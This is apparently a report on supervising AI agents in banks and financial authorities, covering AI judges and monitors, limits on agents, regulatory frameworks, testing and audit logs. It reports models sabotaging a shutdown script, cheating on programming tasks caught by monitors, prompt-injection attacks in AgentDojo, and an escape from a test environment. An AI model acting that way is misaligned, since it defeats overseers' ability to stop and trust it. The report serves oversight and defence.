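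In May 2026, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, published a toolkit for authorities that oversee firms' use of AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes the tools as practical but non-binding, covering the whole life of a system and technologies from traditional machine learning to agents. The toolkit reports trials of "AI as a judge", in which one AI system assesses another's output. The trials show that financial authorities take the idea seriously, but an authority would need the judge's error rates before relying on it. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026) describes IOSCO's plan to review firms' practices in governance, disclosure and record-keeping next. That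 review would be a good opportunity to ask firms how often their monitors are wrong.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early study of AI judges, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked models to choose the better of two chatbot answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. Current models are much stronger, so this figure may no longer hold, but a bank can easily repeat the test on its own monitor.

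Judging is harder when a wrong answer looks good. *JudgeBench* (Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could pick the objectively correct answer from a pair of answers to a difficult question. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, chose correctly about 75% of the time. A judge that cannot solve a problem may have trouble recognising a bad solution. In more recent tests by Rahman and colleagues, each of the six leading models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of long agent runs.

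Agreement with people is also a misleading measure for case B, because most closures are correct. A monitor that approved every closure would agree with a perfect investigator 98% of the time but catch none of the incorrect ones.

How much a monitor catches also depends on what it can read. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used GPT-4o to look for cheating by a more capable model on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating the researchers were looking for when it could read the agent's reasoning, but 60% when it saw only the agent's actions. A weaker model can therefore usefully monitor a stronger one.

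The result probably applies better to some failures in case B than to others. An agent that closes 6,000 old alerts to meet a target may write down that plan, and a monitor could spot it. An agent that mistakes a shell company for a furniture importer will write nothing suspicious. To catch that mistake, the monitor has to understand the customer better than the agent did or have evidence the agent lacked.

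### Who checks the monitor

An AI monitor that makes many mistakes can still help people decide where to look, so it doesn't have to be perfect before anyone can rely on it. If it did, using AI to watch AI would fail, because each monitor would seem to need another to catch its mistakes, without end.

Let e be the share of the agents' decisions that are wrong, c the share of wrong decisions that the monitor flags, and f the share of correct decisions that it flags by mistake. Then

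share of flagged decisions that are wrong = ec / (ec + (1 − e)f)

Suppose the monitor in case B catches 70% of the wrong decisions (c) and flags 5% of the correct ones (f). Out of 10,000 decisions, it flags 140 of the 200 errors and 490 correct decisions, so only 22% of its flags are right. Reviewers need about 32 hours to check all 630 flags at three minutes each. If they spent the same time on randomly chosen decisions, they would find about 13 errors instead of 140. The monitor would be useless for choosing which decisions to review only if c fell to f, because its flags would then be no better than a random sample.

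The bank still has to verify that the monitor catches 70% of errors, and if it used a third model to do this, that model would need checking too. Investigators can instead check a random sample of the decisions that the monitor did not flag. If they check 100 a day for 20 working days, they should find about 13 errors. That would give a rough but useful estimate that the monitor misses between about 30 and 100 errors a day. If the monitor stopped working and flagged nothing, the same sample would contain about 40 errors, enough for the bank to notice the failure.

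Investigators also make mistakes, so their sample does not logically end the regress. Two investigators can examine some of the same files independently, and the bank can compare their results with planted errors and later court cases. Each of these checks can be wrong, but their errors are less likely to overlap than those of a series of similar language models.

A monitor can make oversight worse if people check less because of it. Suppose investigators read every proposed account freeze and catch 60 of every 100 bad ones. The bank then adds a monitor that flags 50 of every 100 bad freezes, and the investigators start reading only the flagged cases. They now catch at most 50, even if they recognise every bad freeze they read. The bank would have done better if investigators had kept reading every case and treated a flag as a reason to look more closely.

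In case A, an AI monitor could take over routine checks of figures and quotations against their sources. It would help much less in judging whether the board challenges management enough, because agreement between a second model and the first would show the examiner only that both models produced the same assessment from the minutes.

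## Limits on what an agent may do

Reviewers and monitors look for mistakes in what an agent has done or proposes to do. A bank or an authority can also restrict what the agent can do. An agent with no tool for writing to customers cannot tip off a money launderer, even if it has lost its instructions and nobody is monitoring it.

Here, a limit is a rule built into the program that carries out the model's requests, or into the systems that program connects to. An instruction to the agent such as "never contact customers" does not count.

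### How each limit works

A bank has to decide what an agent is for before it can decide what to forbid. Suppose the bank in case B builds its agents to handle alerts about ordinary households. Six months later, a manager with a backlog gives them alerts about foreign banks, which nobody has tested them on. The bank can guard against this kind of drift by turning the agents' defined purpose into a rule that rejects any alert about a customer outside the approved groups, rather than only stating the purpose in a policy document.

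The next limit is to give the agents only the permissions they need for that purpose. In case B, they need to read customer files and payments and write to the case notes, but not to delete anything. When the life insurer's testers got an agent to try to delete data files, the outcome depended on whether the agent's account had permission to delete them. A bank can also grant permissions for one task at a time. An agent working on the furniture importer's alert could then open only the file with that customer number, not the file of the customer with nearly the same name. However, launderers often work through several linked accounts, so the agent would need a way to request access to them.

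An agent with a separate identity has its own login. If an agent uses an investigator's login instead, it can do everything that person can do, and the alerts it closes appear in the log under the investigator's name, even though the investigator never saw them. If all the agents share one login, the bank cannot shut off one without shutting off the rest.

Caps limit the damage from errors that the other limits fail to prevent. Suppose a payments agent can send at most €2,000 per payment. That cap alone achieves little, because the agent could send €50,000 in 25 payments. With a second cap of 200 payments a day, it can misdirect at most €400,000 a day, or €2 million if the bank takes five days to notice.

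A cap has to block an agent's action, not just warn about it, because an agent would probably get past a dismissible warning at least as easily as a human trader. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order worth $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed the warnings about the rest, and Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

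A bank can protect against an agent that someone has misled by letting the agent propose actions but not execute them. For example, the agent investigating an alert can fill in a short form with the alert number, its verdict and the payment records it relied on. A separate program then checks the form and closes the alert. The form has no space for free text, so a misleading sentence in a customer's invoice cannot reach the program, but a wrong verdict caused by that sentence still can.

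An automatic stop suspends the agents when a measurement goes out of range. In case B, investigators who recheck 500 random decisions a day find about 10 errors at the usual error rate of 2%. Suppose the bank suspends the agents whenever the daily count exceeds 20. At the usual rate, chance alone would trigger the stop less than once in two years. If the error rate tripled to 6%, the stop would almost certainly trigger on the first day. But if only the errors on student accounts doubled, from 50 to 100 a day, the overall rate would rise to 2.5%, and the agents would probably run for another month or more.

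The agents must also be unable to disable or alter the mechanism that shuts them down. Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found in 2025 that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script so that they could finish a simple task, even when they were instructed to allow the shutdown. The bank needs a plan for handling the 10,000 alerts that will keep arriving each day while the agents are off.

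Rollback means returning to an earlier state after something goes wrong. Restoring last week's version of the software does not undo what this week's version did. To undo those actions, the bank needs a record on every closed alert of which agent and version closed it, so that it can reopen the affected alerts.

Rolling back software can make a fault worse, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. Knight installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and obsolete code on the eighth began sending unintended orders. Staff then removed the new software from the other seven, which triggered the old code there too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. An automatic stop would have prevented most of that loss, even if nobody yet understood the fault.

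### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence*, a supervisory framework issued on 4 November 2026, is the most detailed official treatment of these limits in banking. It covers banks' AI, mainly generative and agentic AI, because the agency's model-risk principles already apply to older kinds. It uses the administration's term "SI" throughout.

The framework has sixteen components in six pillars. Human controls and cybersecurity each belong to two pillars.

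| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the agent may take | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human controls (in and on the loop); cybersecurity; compliance with the law; privacy; management of data; model risk |
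| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; human controls (in and on the loop); monitoring of performance; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence there is that controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

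Several of the limits described above appear in the OCC's supervisory framework, whose components are described in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Under permitted use, a bank may document what an agent is for and not for, who or what may start it, which data and systems it can reach, and when it needs human review or suspension. Under cybersecurity, the bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of the attack surface, meaning the parts of a system that an attacker can exploit. Under resilience, it may test how it would suspend a more autonomous agent and recover afterwards. The resilience component also covers outside agents that reach the bank through its own channels, such as one that a customer uses to move money.

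The OCC repeats "may" deliberately. The framework guides examiners and sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC also tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate risk category. If an agent wrongly refuses loans, the examiner should look at the credit and compliance risks this creates, much as if a person had refused them. This keeps the problem with the staff who understand lending. But a weakness shared by agents in lending, payments and compliance, such as one login with too much access, could look minor to each department. The OCC partly allows for this by suggesting that the framework may help identify how SI risk spreads between categories.

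The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. A bank may classify a use by those consequences, how much agency it has transferred to the system, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, with sample definitions. Banks do not have to use this method, so two banks could reasonably put the same agent in different tiers.

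### Three systems, classified by consequence

The ratings below apply the principle to specific systems. They are one interpretation of it and do not use the OCC's sample tiers. The first system belongs to an authority, so the framework doesn't govern it, but the same reasoning applies.

| System | If it fails | Who acts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that only drafts case A's finding | The examiner receives a wrong draft | A person, after reading it | Low, if the reading is real |
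| Agents that close case B's alerts | Money laundering continues unnoticed | The agents | High |
| Simple rules-based agent that can start payments | Money goes to the wrong place | The agent | High, or moderate with tight caps |

The drafting agent is probably the most sophisticated of the three, since it reads minutes, weighs evidence and writes persuasive prose. But it cannot send anything to the bank, and an examiner who rejects a bad draft loses only an hour or so. A low rating is reasonable as long as examiners do reject bad drafts.

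The agents in case B deserve a high risk rating, even though closing an alert looks harmless. Nobody is likely to notice their worst errors, and the bank may face a penalty years later for what the agents missed.

The payments agent follows a few fixed rules, such as paying any invoice that matches an order. The OCC uses almost this example, noting that a simple agent authorised to start transactions could present greater risk than a sophisticated model limited to internal drafting. That is right, because a wrong rule moves money as soon as it runs. However, a list of approved recipients and a cap of €400,000 a day limit the damage, and an unpaid supplier will complain within weeks. With those controls, I would rate the payments agent as less risky than the agents in case B, whose errors have no such limit and produce no complaints.

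If a bank rates the payments agent as moderate risk because of its caps, someone may later argue that a moderate-risk system doesn't need such tight caps. The bank should therefore rate each agent twice, once without its limits and once with them, and specify that the lower rating holds only while the limits stay in place.

The principle accounts for how bad a failure would be, but not for how likely it is or how easily anyone would spot it. A language model with the same payment permissions as the rules-based agent could do as much damage at worst, but a forged invoice can lead it to do something that a fixed rule would never allow. Sophistication is a poor basis for deciding which agents need strict control, but it should affect how much testing those agents get. Morrison Foerster lists explainability among the factors in the OCC's risk classification, so the framework takes some account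 of such differences between agents.

### A draft that staff nearly always adopt

If the examiners in case A adopt 39 of every 40 drafts, the agent may in practice be deciding which banks receive findings, even though it has no formal power. SCHUFA's score could similarly determine who received a loan.

The share of wrong drafts that examiners adopt is a better measure of whether the agent is really an assistant than the overall adoption rate, which may be high because the drafts are good. Suppose 4 of the year's 40 drafts are wrong. If the agent issued findings by itself, all 4 would reach the banks. If examiners adopt 20% of wrong drafts, fewer than one a year reaches the banks on average, and the agent really is an assistant. If they adopt 80%, about three reach the banks. The examiners then stop only a fifth of the errors, and the authority should control the agent almost as strictly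 as one that issues findings itself.

The OCC's principle can lead to this result because it accounts for the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight, but only if the institution measures that oversight instead of inferring it from an organisation chart. The phrase "internal drafting assistance" makes this mistake easy because it describes where the text goes but not how people use it.

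Most technical limits are useless here because the agent already has read-only access and cannot execute anything. The harm occurs when an examiner with full authority acts on the agent's drafts. The supervisory authority could cap the number of drafts each examiner receives in a week, or have the agent deliver the evidence without a proposed conclusion. Either measure would save examiners less time.

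### Singapore and the FSB

Singapore has gone further in describing limits specific to agents. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance for organisations in any industry. Under the framework, organisations should start at the design stage by choosing suitable uses, giving each agent only the tools and data it needs, and ensuring they can take a malfunctioning agent offline. The framework also covers agents' identities, including how to trace an agent to a responsible person or department, and calls for human approval at significant checkpoints.

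The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's banks, proposed separate guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. The guidelines cover agents, and firms would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. The complexity and reliance ratings differ usefully from the OCC's approach. Rating complexity helps identify risks that a test based on consequences alone would miss, and rating reliance directly addresses drafts that staff nearly always adopt. A bank under the OCC could reach the same ratings, but with more work.

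The FSB's final guidance is broader and covers mechanisms in less detail. DIGIT lists its 12 practices as four on governance of the whole organisation and eight on the life cycle of an AI system. None of the headings is about permissions or permitted uses, so limits on agents have to fit under others, such as human oversight and cybersecurity. The guidance is clearest on agents where it calls for approval triggers. Like the Singaporean proposal, it takes a system's complexity into account.

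The Singaporean framework for agents is the most practical of these documents for a bank deciding how to build an agent. The OCC's document is more useful for deciding which agents deserve the effort.

### Industry's objections to prescriptive limits

Banks generally accept that agents need limits, but they object to authorities prescribing them. GFMA wanted the FSB to focus on accountability, traceability and oversight, which a bank could achieve in different ways. American bank associations have long complained that examiners turn flexible guidance into a checklist.

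There is a good argument against setting the same detailed limits for every bank and every agent. A cap of €2,000 a payment might suit refunds to households but make an agent useless for paying suppliers. A rule that required human approval for every account freeze would slow down the response to a fraud in progress. A small bank could spend its whole budget on controls that make sense only for a large one. Rules also go out of date quickly. One written for the agents of early 2025 might have dealt at length with chatbots and missed teams of agents.

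An authority can require a limit without choosing the number. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2010 market access rule makes stockbrokers set financial thresholds in advance and block orders that exceed them, but each broker chooses its own thresholds. After Knight's software ran out of control two years later, the Commission used the rule to fine the firm $12 million for inadequate safeguards. Authorities could likewise require a bank to cap any agent that moves money and to have a tested way of stopping it. The bank would still have plenty of freedom, and a well-run bank would probably want both safeguards anyway.

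For now, the industry has largely got the form of guidance it wanted. Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB's June draft was not meant to set an international standard or prescribe an approach, and the final practices are voluntary. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden still expects the practices to influence supervisors and advises firms to compare their own governance with them. Banks will probably treat the OCC's framework the same way, because it shows them what an examiner may ask.

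It is less certain that examiners can do much with the answers. In August, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another US bank supervisor, finalised standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. If an examiner finds that an agent can delete customer records but has never done so, the bank could argue that the weakness is not a material financial risk because it has lost nothing. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The concern seems justified for agents, because it is best to criticise an excessive permission before anything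 goes wrong.

### What tests show, and what limits cannot do

The best measurements of such limits come from computer security. In *AgentDojo* (2024), Debenedetti and colleagues gave agents 97 tasks in simulated settings, including workplaces and a bank account, and planted malicious instructions in the material the agents read. With no defence, the attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded roughly half the time. When the researchers had the model choose the tools it needed before reading any of that material, and blocked all the others, the success rate fell to 7.5%.

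This simple restriction has a large effect, but in 17% of the test cases, the tools that the agent needed for its task were enough to carry out the attack. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill needs a tool for sending money, and an attacker can use that same tool without needing any others.

Stricter designs make agents somewhat less useful. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and other researchers built a system that fixes the agent's plan before it reads any documents and controls where each piece of data can go. It completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks with a guarantee against the attacks it was designed for, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. A bank might accept that reduction for payments, but fixing the plan in advance works poorly for investigations, where each discovery should change what the agent looks at next.

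These experiments test permissions against attackers. No published test appears to measure how much caps, separate identities, automatic stops or rollback reduce the harm from agents in a bank, or to compare the same supervisory agents with and without such limits. The OCC, Singapore and the FSB are therefore relying on experience with human staff and older software. That experience is relevant, and the case for caps is persuasive on arithmetic alone, but nobody knows how often a stop would trigger too late. A bank could find out fairly cheaply by running its agents on a copy of last year's alerts, planting faults, and recording how many alerts are wrongly closed before each limit takes effect.

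Limits also depend on the software that enforces them. The Express Tribune reported that the July break-in at Hugging Face began with an escape from a controlled test environment. The agents in case B do much more routine work and are unlikely to attack anything. A bank should still test whether its limits work, because a rule that the agent can edit or bypass restricts it no more than an instruction does.

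Permissions limit which actions an agent can take, but even perfect enforcement doesn't ensure that the agent uses good judgement. Suppose an agent in case B reads the right customer's file, checks the payments, mistakes a shell company for a furniture importer and closes the alert. It has used only permitted tools, stayed within every cap and acted under its own identity, so the software cannot distinguish this closure from a correct one. The bank could remove the agent's power to close alerts, but it would then need investigators to do that work again.

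Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination. An agent may have permission to read confidential files and to search the web. If it types a customer's name and the reason for the investigation into a search engine, it has sent confidential information outside the bank without exceeding either permission. A bank that approves permissions one at a time will miss this risk.

Narrow permissions can make an agent's judgement worse. In case A, the authority might restrict the drafting agent to the board and committee papers, because the review is about those papers. The agent could then never open the internal auditors' June report on the 400 loan files.

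## Testing, audit records and why model validation is not enough

An authority that narrows an agent's permissions needs to know whether doing so made the agent's findings worse, and it can only find out by testing. Banks already have a standard way to test the formulas they use for decisions, called model validation, but it suits a loan scorecard much better than an agent.

### How banks validate a model

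Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a formula that uses their income, existing debt and missed payments. Before the bank relies on the formula, staff who did not build it examine it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, describes three parts to this work.

The first part of validation is conceptual soundness, or whether the design makes sense. A validator might ask why missed payments count for more than income, and whether the data came from borrowers like the bank's own. The second is outcomes analysis, which compares the formula's predictions with what happened. If the formula predicted 600 defaults among 20,000 borrowers and 900 defaulted, the bank needs to repair it. The third is ongoing monitoring, which continues after launch because customers and markets change.

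This works because the formula stays the same until the bank changes it. The validator knows exactly which inputs the formula uses, and the same inputs always produce the same score. The results of a test from last spring therefore still apply to the formula the bank uses today.

### What agents change

When agents reason autonomously, nobody can list their inputs in advance. The scorecard has three known inputs, but the agents in case A choose which minutes to read. The agents also have no formula to inspect. The US guidance accepts that validators of some models may have to rely on measures of interpretability instead of theory. However, the PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) warns that popular measures, including SHAP, can rank inputs wrongly when the inputs are correlated, as they usually are. These measures are also designed for tables of figures, whereas an agent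 reads documents.

An agent that plans in multiple steps can take different paths from the same starting point, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. It might search for "missing approval" on Monday and "credit exceptions" on Tuesday, open different documents each time, and reach different conclusions about the same bank. A single successful test therefore doesn't show that the agent will succeed when it takes another path.

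Some agents also keep notes between tasks, and Ren and colleagues point out that these can shape later decisions. If an agent in case B wrongly notes in March that a furniture importer is harmless, it may read that note in June and close a new alert that it would otherwise have escalated. Testing the agent with an empty memory would not reveal this problem.

When decisions are distributed, parts of the system can change without the bank changing anything. A database can get a new column, a search tool can rank its results differently, or a vendor can replace the language model. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of UK financial firms' high-materiality systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). A bank can ask a provider to keep serving one version of a model, but Han argues that this does not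 preserve everything else the decision depended on.

The Bank of England (2026) held three roundtables with banks and insurers, where several participants said that traditional validation would not be sustainable in its current form as the use of agents grows. They wanted less emphasis on how a model turns inputs into outputs, and more on testing, monitoring and limits for the system as a whole.

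### Three countries' guidance

In April 2026, the US guidance SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, which had set the standard since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models used for anti-money-laundering work. A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". In case B, the new guidance would therefore cover a statistical model that raises alerts, but not the agents that close them.

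The UK and Canada have no such exclusion. The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) introduced the *Model risk management principles for banks* and applies them to every type of model, regardless of technology. Under these principles, a model's inputs and outputs can be qualitative, so the principles can cover a system that reads a customer's file and writes a verdict. In November 2026, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) added expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop agentic products for financial services.

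Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), names AI in its definition of a model. When respondents asked for a narrower definition, OSFI kept it "intentionally broad". OSFI's *Guideline E-23* also comes closest to addressing vendors' changes. It tells institutions to track version updates in outside components and to review a model after changes to its algorithms, data or supporting components.

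| Guidance | What counts as a model | Agents | Which firms, and from when |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | A complex quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates | Excluded | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets, since April 2026 |
| UK, SS1/23 | A quantitative method, with inputs and outputs of any kind | Not excluded | Banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements, since May 2024 |
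| Canada, E-23 | A method, including AI, that processes data to generate results | Not excluded | All federally regulated financial institutions, from May 2027 |

None of the three covers the authority's own agents in case A, so an authority has to set its own standard.

There is a reasonable case for the American exclusion. An opinion article in American Banker argues that the technology is changing too quickly for any fixed framework, and that existing expectations on risk management still apply. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the guidance the same way. Extending the old methods to agents could also do harm, because a bank might produce a long validation report on a system that its vendor replaces a month later.

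The main argument against excluding agents from SR 26-2 is that banks get the least guidance on the systems they understand least. Another article in American Banker says the agencies left bankers to sort out many concerns about agentic AI themselves. The exclusion also gives banks a reason to relabel existing models, since a bank that puts a language model in front of its old scorecard and calls the combination an agent can argue that the guidance no longer applies. This incentive is fairly weak, though, because failing to follow SR 26-2 does not lead to supervisory criticism.

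The exclusion makes sense for detailed validation methods, which nobody has yet worked out for agents, but much less for basic duties such as keeping an inventory, naming an owner and retesting after a change. Those duties do not depend on how the technology works, and Canada's guideline shows that an authority can write them broadly enough to last. The OCC's non-binding November framework for examiners partly fills the gap. According to Morrison Foerster, it suggests that banks adapt their checks to systems whose results vary and whose providers keep updating them.

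Broader definitions do not solve the practical problem either. Under the UK principles, a bank should satisfy itself that a vendor has validated its model to the bank's own standards. This is difficult if the language model's developer will not share its validation data, which GFMA says is usual.

### Testing whole tasks

An institution can instead give the complete system a realistic task and check the result. In the liquidity example, every agent would have passed a separate test, and the error appeared only when they worked together.

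Suppose the authority in case A collects 40 finished reviews on which its senior examiners agree, and runs the agents ten times on each file. If 5% of the runs reach the wrong finding, the right response depends on how the errors are distributed. The agents might fail every time on two of the files, perhaps because both banks have an unusual structure, and the authority could then keep such banks for human examiners. If the errors are instead scattered across the files, no bank is safe to leave to the agents, but running each review several times could expose disagreement between runs.

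Old files are flawed as test material because the model's training data may include what happened to the bank afterwards. If one of the 40 banks later collapsed, the training data probably covers the collapse, and the model may call the bank's funding weak for that reason. Ren and colleagues review several studies of this effect in finance. In one, models reproduced exact past values of economic indicators and share indexes even when told not to. They could also infer masked company names and dates from small clues, so removing the bank's name may not be enough. In another study, the Sharpe ratio of trading agents, which measures return relative to risk, fell by 51% to 62% once the test period moved past the end of the models' training data. The authority should therefore include recent or invented files that cannot be in any model's training data.

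The authority can test agents with planted weaknesses even when it doesn't know everything that is wrong with a bank. It can make two copies of the bank's file and add a serious weakness to only one, such as a footnote that reveals a large loan to a director. Good agents report the loan in that copy and raise no such concern about the other. If they criticise lending to insiders in both, they are not responding to the evidence. The test only covers weaknesses that somebody thought to plant.

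Tests also need to include bad data. The PRA warns in its slides that firms often test models on clean, carefully prepared data and then use them in noisy or hostile conditions, which makes the test results too optimistic. The authority could delete one quarterly return, or make the database return an error halfway through a review. The agents should then report the gap, and they fail the test if their draft discusses all eight quarters as though the data were complete.

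A bank can test its agents against hostile data by planting text in the invoices and web pages they read. In one study that Ren and colleagues cite, researchers altered headlines on a single day, using hidden text and look-alike letters that a human reader would probably have missed. This lowered trading systems' annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by as much as 17.7.

### Testing again after a change

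A test result describes the system on the day of the test. Han concludes that an institution should renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the orchestration or the retained evidence materially changes. It is hard to decide which changes are material. For example, whoever wrote the handover template that dropped the liquidity warning probably thought of it as a formatting detail.

The PRA suggests tracking small changes too, because they can add up to a large one without anyone approving it. It also observes that checking a model every six months may not be often enough if the model can adjust itself. A bank faces much the same problem when a provider can change a hosted language model at any time.

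A bank can detect some unannounced changes by running the same 100 old alerts through its agents every night. If the agents usually change their verdict on two or three alerts but one night change it on 15, something is different, and the bank can stop them closing alerts until it finds the cause. It should also keep a second set of alerts that the developers never see, because people who know the test will tune the system to pass it.

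### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the bank in case B tests its agents on 300 randomly chosen alerts, and they make no serious error. Their true error rate could still be about 1%. If each run has probability p of a serious error, and the runs are independent, the chance that all 300 are clean is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest error rate that the test cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

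(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

According to the statistical rule of three, after n runs without an error, the error rate is probably no higher than 3/n. It may be far lower, or even zero, but the test has not shown that.

If the agents make 10,000 decisions a day, a serious error rate of 1% means 100 serious errors a day. To show that they make no more than about one a day, the bank would need 30,000 test runs without a serious error. If an investigator takes 20 minutes to establish the right answer for each alert, checking those runs would take 10,000 hours.

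Repeating the same alerts does not solve this. If the 300 runs are 30 alerts tested ten times each, and the agents always give the same verdict on the same alert, the bank has only 30 separate results. The error rate could then be about 10%.

Random alerts are also a poor test of whether agents catch money laundering. If 1% of alerts involve real laundering, there is about a 5% chance that 300 random alerts include no real case, and an agent that closed every alert without reading it would then pass. The bank should therefore test separately on known laundering cases. If the agents escalate all 300 cases in such a test, they probably miss no more than about 1% of similar cases. But somebody has already caught these cases, so the result may not hold for laundering that has so far gone undetected.

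Checks on live decisions can provide far more evidence than testing before launch. Investigators recheck 500 random decisions each day, which adds up to 30,000 in 60 working days. If the vendor replaces the agents' model in week eight, the count has to start again. Until the count is complete, the bank could allow the agents only to recommend closures, and then let them close alerts themselves if the results are good enough. SR 26-2 similarly advises a bank that must use an ordinary model before validation is complete to limit its use or monitor it more closely.

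### The execution log for case A

Tests estimate how often agents go wrong, but an auditor who questions one finding needs to know what happened in the run that produced it. In case A, the log should contain at least the following.

| Record | What to keep | What it could show an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The model, program, templates and settings in use | Whether the vendor had replaced the model since the last review |
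| Instructions | The examiner's request and all standing instructions, as the model received them at each step | Whether a summary dropped a limit partway through |
| Sources read | Each document's version, when the agent opened it, and the search that found it | That no search would have found the internal auditors' report |
| Tool calls | Every request and the complete reply, including errors | Which filters the agent used to choose similar banks |
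| Messages between agents | The text that one agent sent and the text that the next received | The warning that the template removed |
| Human interventions | Who approved, edited or rejected the draft, and what they had opened | Whether the examiner read anything except the draft |

Audit records need to include each message both as sent and as received. A log of what the reader sent would include the footnote about business deposits, so only comparing it with what the analyst received would reveal that the footnote was lost.

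The program that runs the agents should write this log, and the agents should have no permission to change it. Ren and colleagues rank evidence much as an auditor would, with the agent's own account at the bottom and confirmation from outside the firm at the top. In their invented example, a trading agent's records show 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800. An authority could likewise ask the bank for the bank's copy of a document that the agents quoted. The authority can also keep the reasoning trace, but only as a claim to check.

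### Reconstructing a run and repeating it

Reconstructing a run means using records to establish what the agents did, while repeating it means running the agents again. An authority can succeed at one and fail at the other, although people often treat them as interchangeable.

If the log is complete, the authority can reconstruct an earlier review even after the vendor has withdrawn the model, including which documents the agents read, which banks they compared and where a warning was lost. The authority cannot repeat the review, because running it on a new model would show only how that model behaves.

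Successfully repeating a run can also mislead, because the agents may have reached the same finding by a different route. Han therefore separates reproducing an outcome from reproducing the process or the exact trace behind it. In Han's experiments, some systems appeared reproducible because they had converged on generic decisions, as an agent would if it closed every alert. The experiments also showed that, in real credit applications, a system could be perfectly reproducible after losing the ability to tell applicants apart.

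If the original model is still available, a useful compromise is to rerun it on the logged documents and tool results instead of live data. Suppose the authority does this 20 times. If the model rates the bank's controls as weak in 19 runs, chance probably played little part in the original finding. If it does so in only 11, the finding was close to a coin toss, and the authority should have presented it to the bank much more tentatively. The method fails when the model requests a document that it didn't open in the original run, because the log doesn't contain that document.

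### What research has found about these records

Ren and colleagues surveyed research on trading agents and found that no study recorded everything an auditor would need to reconstruct a single decision. They list ten kinds of evidence that a reviewer needs, most of which correspond to the log above. They could read some studies only as abstracts or summaries, so a few may have recorded more than the survey reports.

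The pattern of gaps is probably more informative than the total. Studies most often recorded the agent's reasoning and stated confidence, which are the weakest evidence. They least often recorded human interventions, outside records such as broker statements, and reruns on identical inputs. Researchers mostly want to know whether an agent makes money, which they can learn without knowing who approved an order. Almost none of the work dealt with audits, incident investigations or supervisory examinations.

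Ren and colleagues also leave open how to find every later decision that one corrupted input affected. In case A, the mistaken liquidity finding could enter next year's file, where the agents would read it as evidence. An authority that logs each document's version could at least search for every run that opened the document containing the finding. The mistake would be harder to trace once an agent had paraphrased it in a summary that other agents then used.

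Han's experiments do not measure how often real banks lose the ability to substantiate a decision. Han leaves that question, and the effects across networks of institutions, for later research. Neither paper studied an authority's own agents.

### Storage, secrecy and logs nobody can read

Storage is the easiest cost to manage. Suppose an agent in case B makes 25 tool calls for each alert and each reply contains 20 kilobytes of text. The replies take up half a megabyte per alert, or 5 gigabytes a day for 10,000 alerts, which any bank can afford to store.

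The program sends the model the whole running record at every step. If the bank saves everything the model receives, it saves the first reply 25 times, the second 24 times, and so on, and the log grows to 65 gigabytes a day. The bank can avoid most of this growth by saving each reply once and noting which replies the model received at each step. It also has to save any summary that replaced part of the record, because the model worked from the summary after that.

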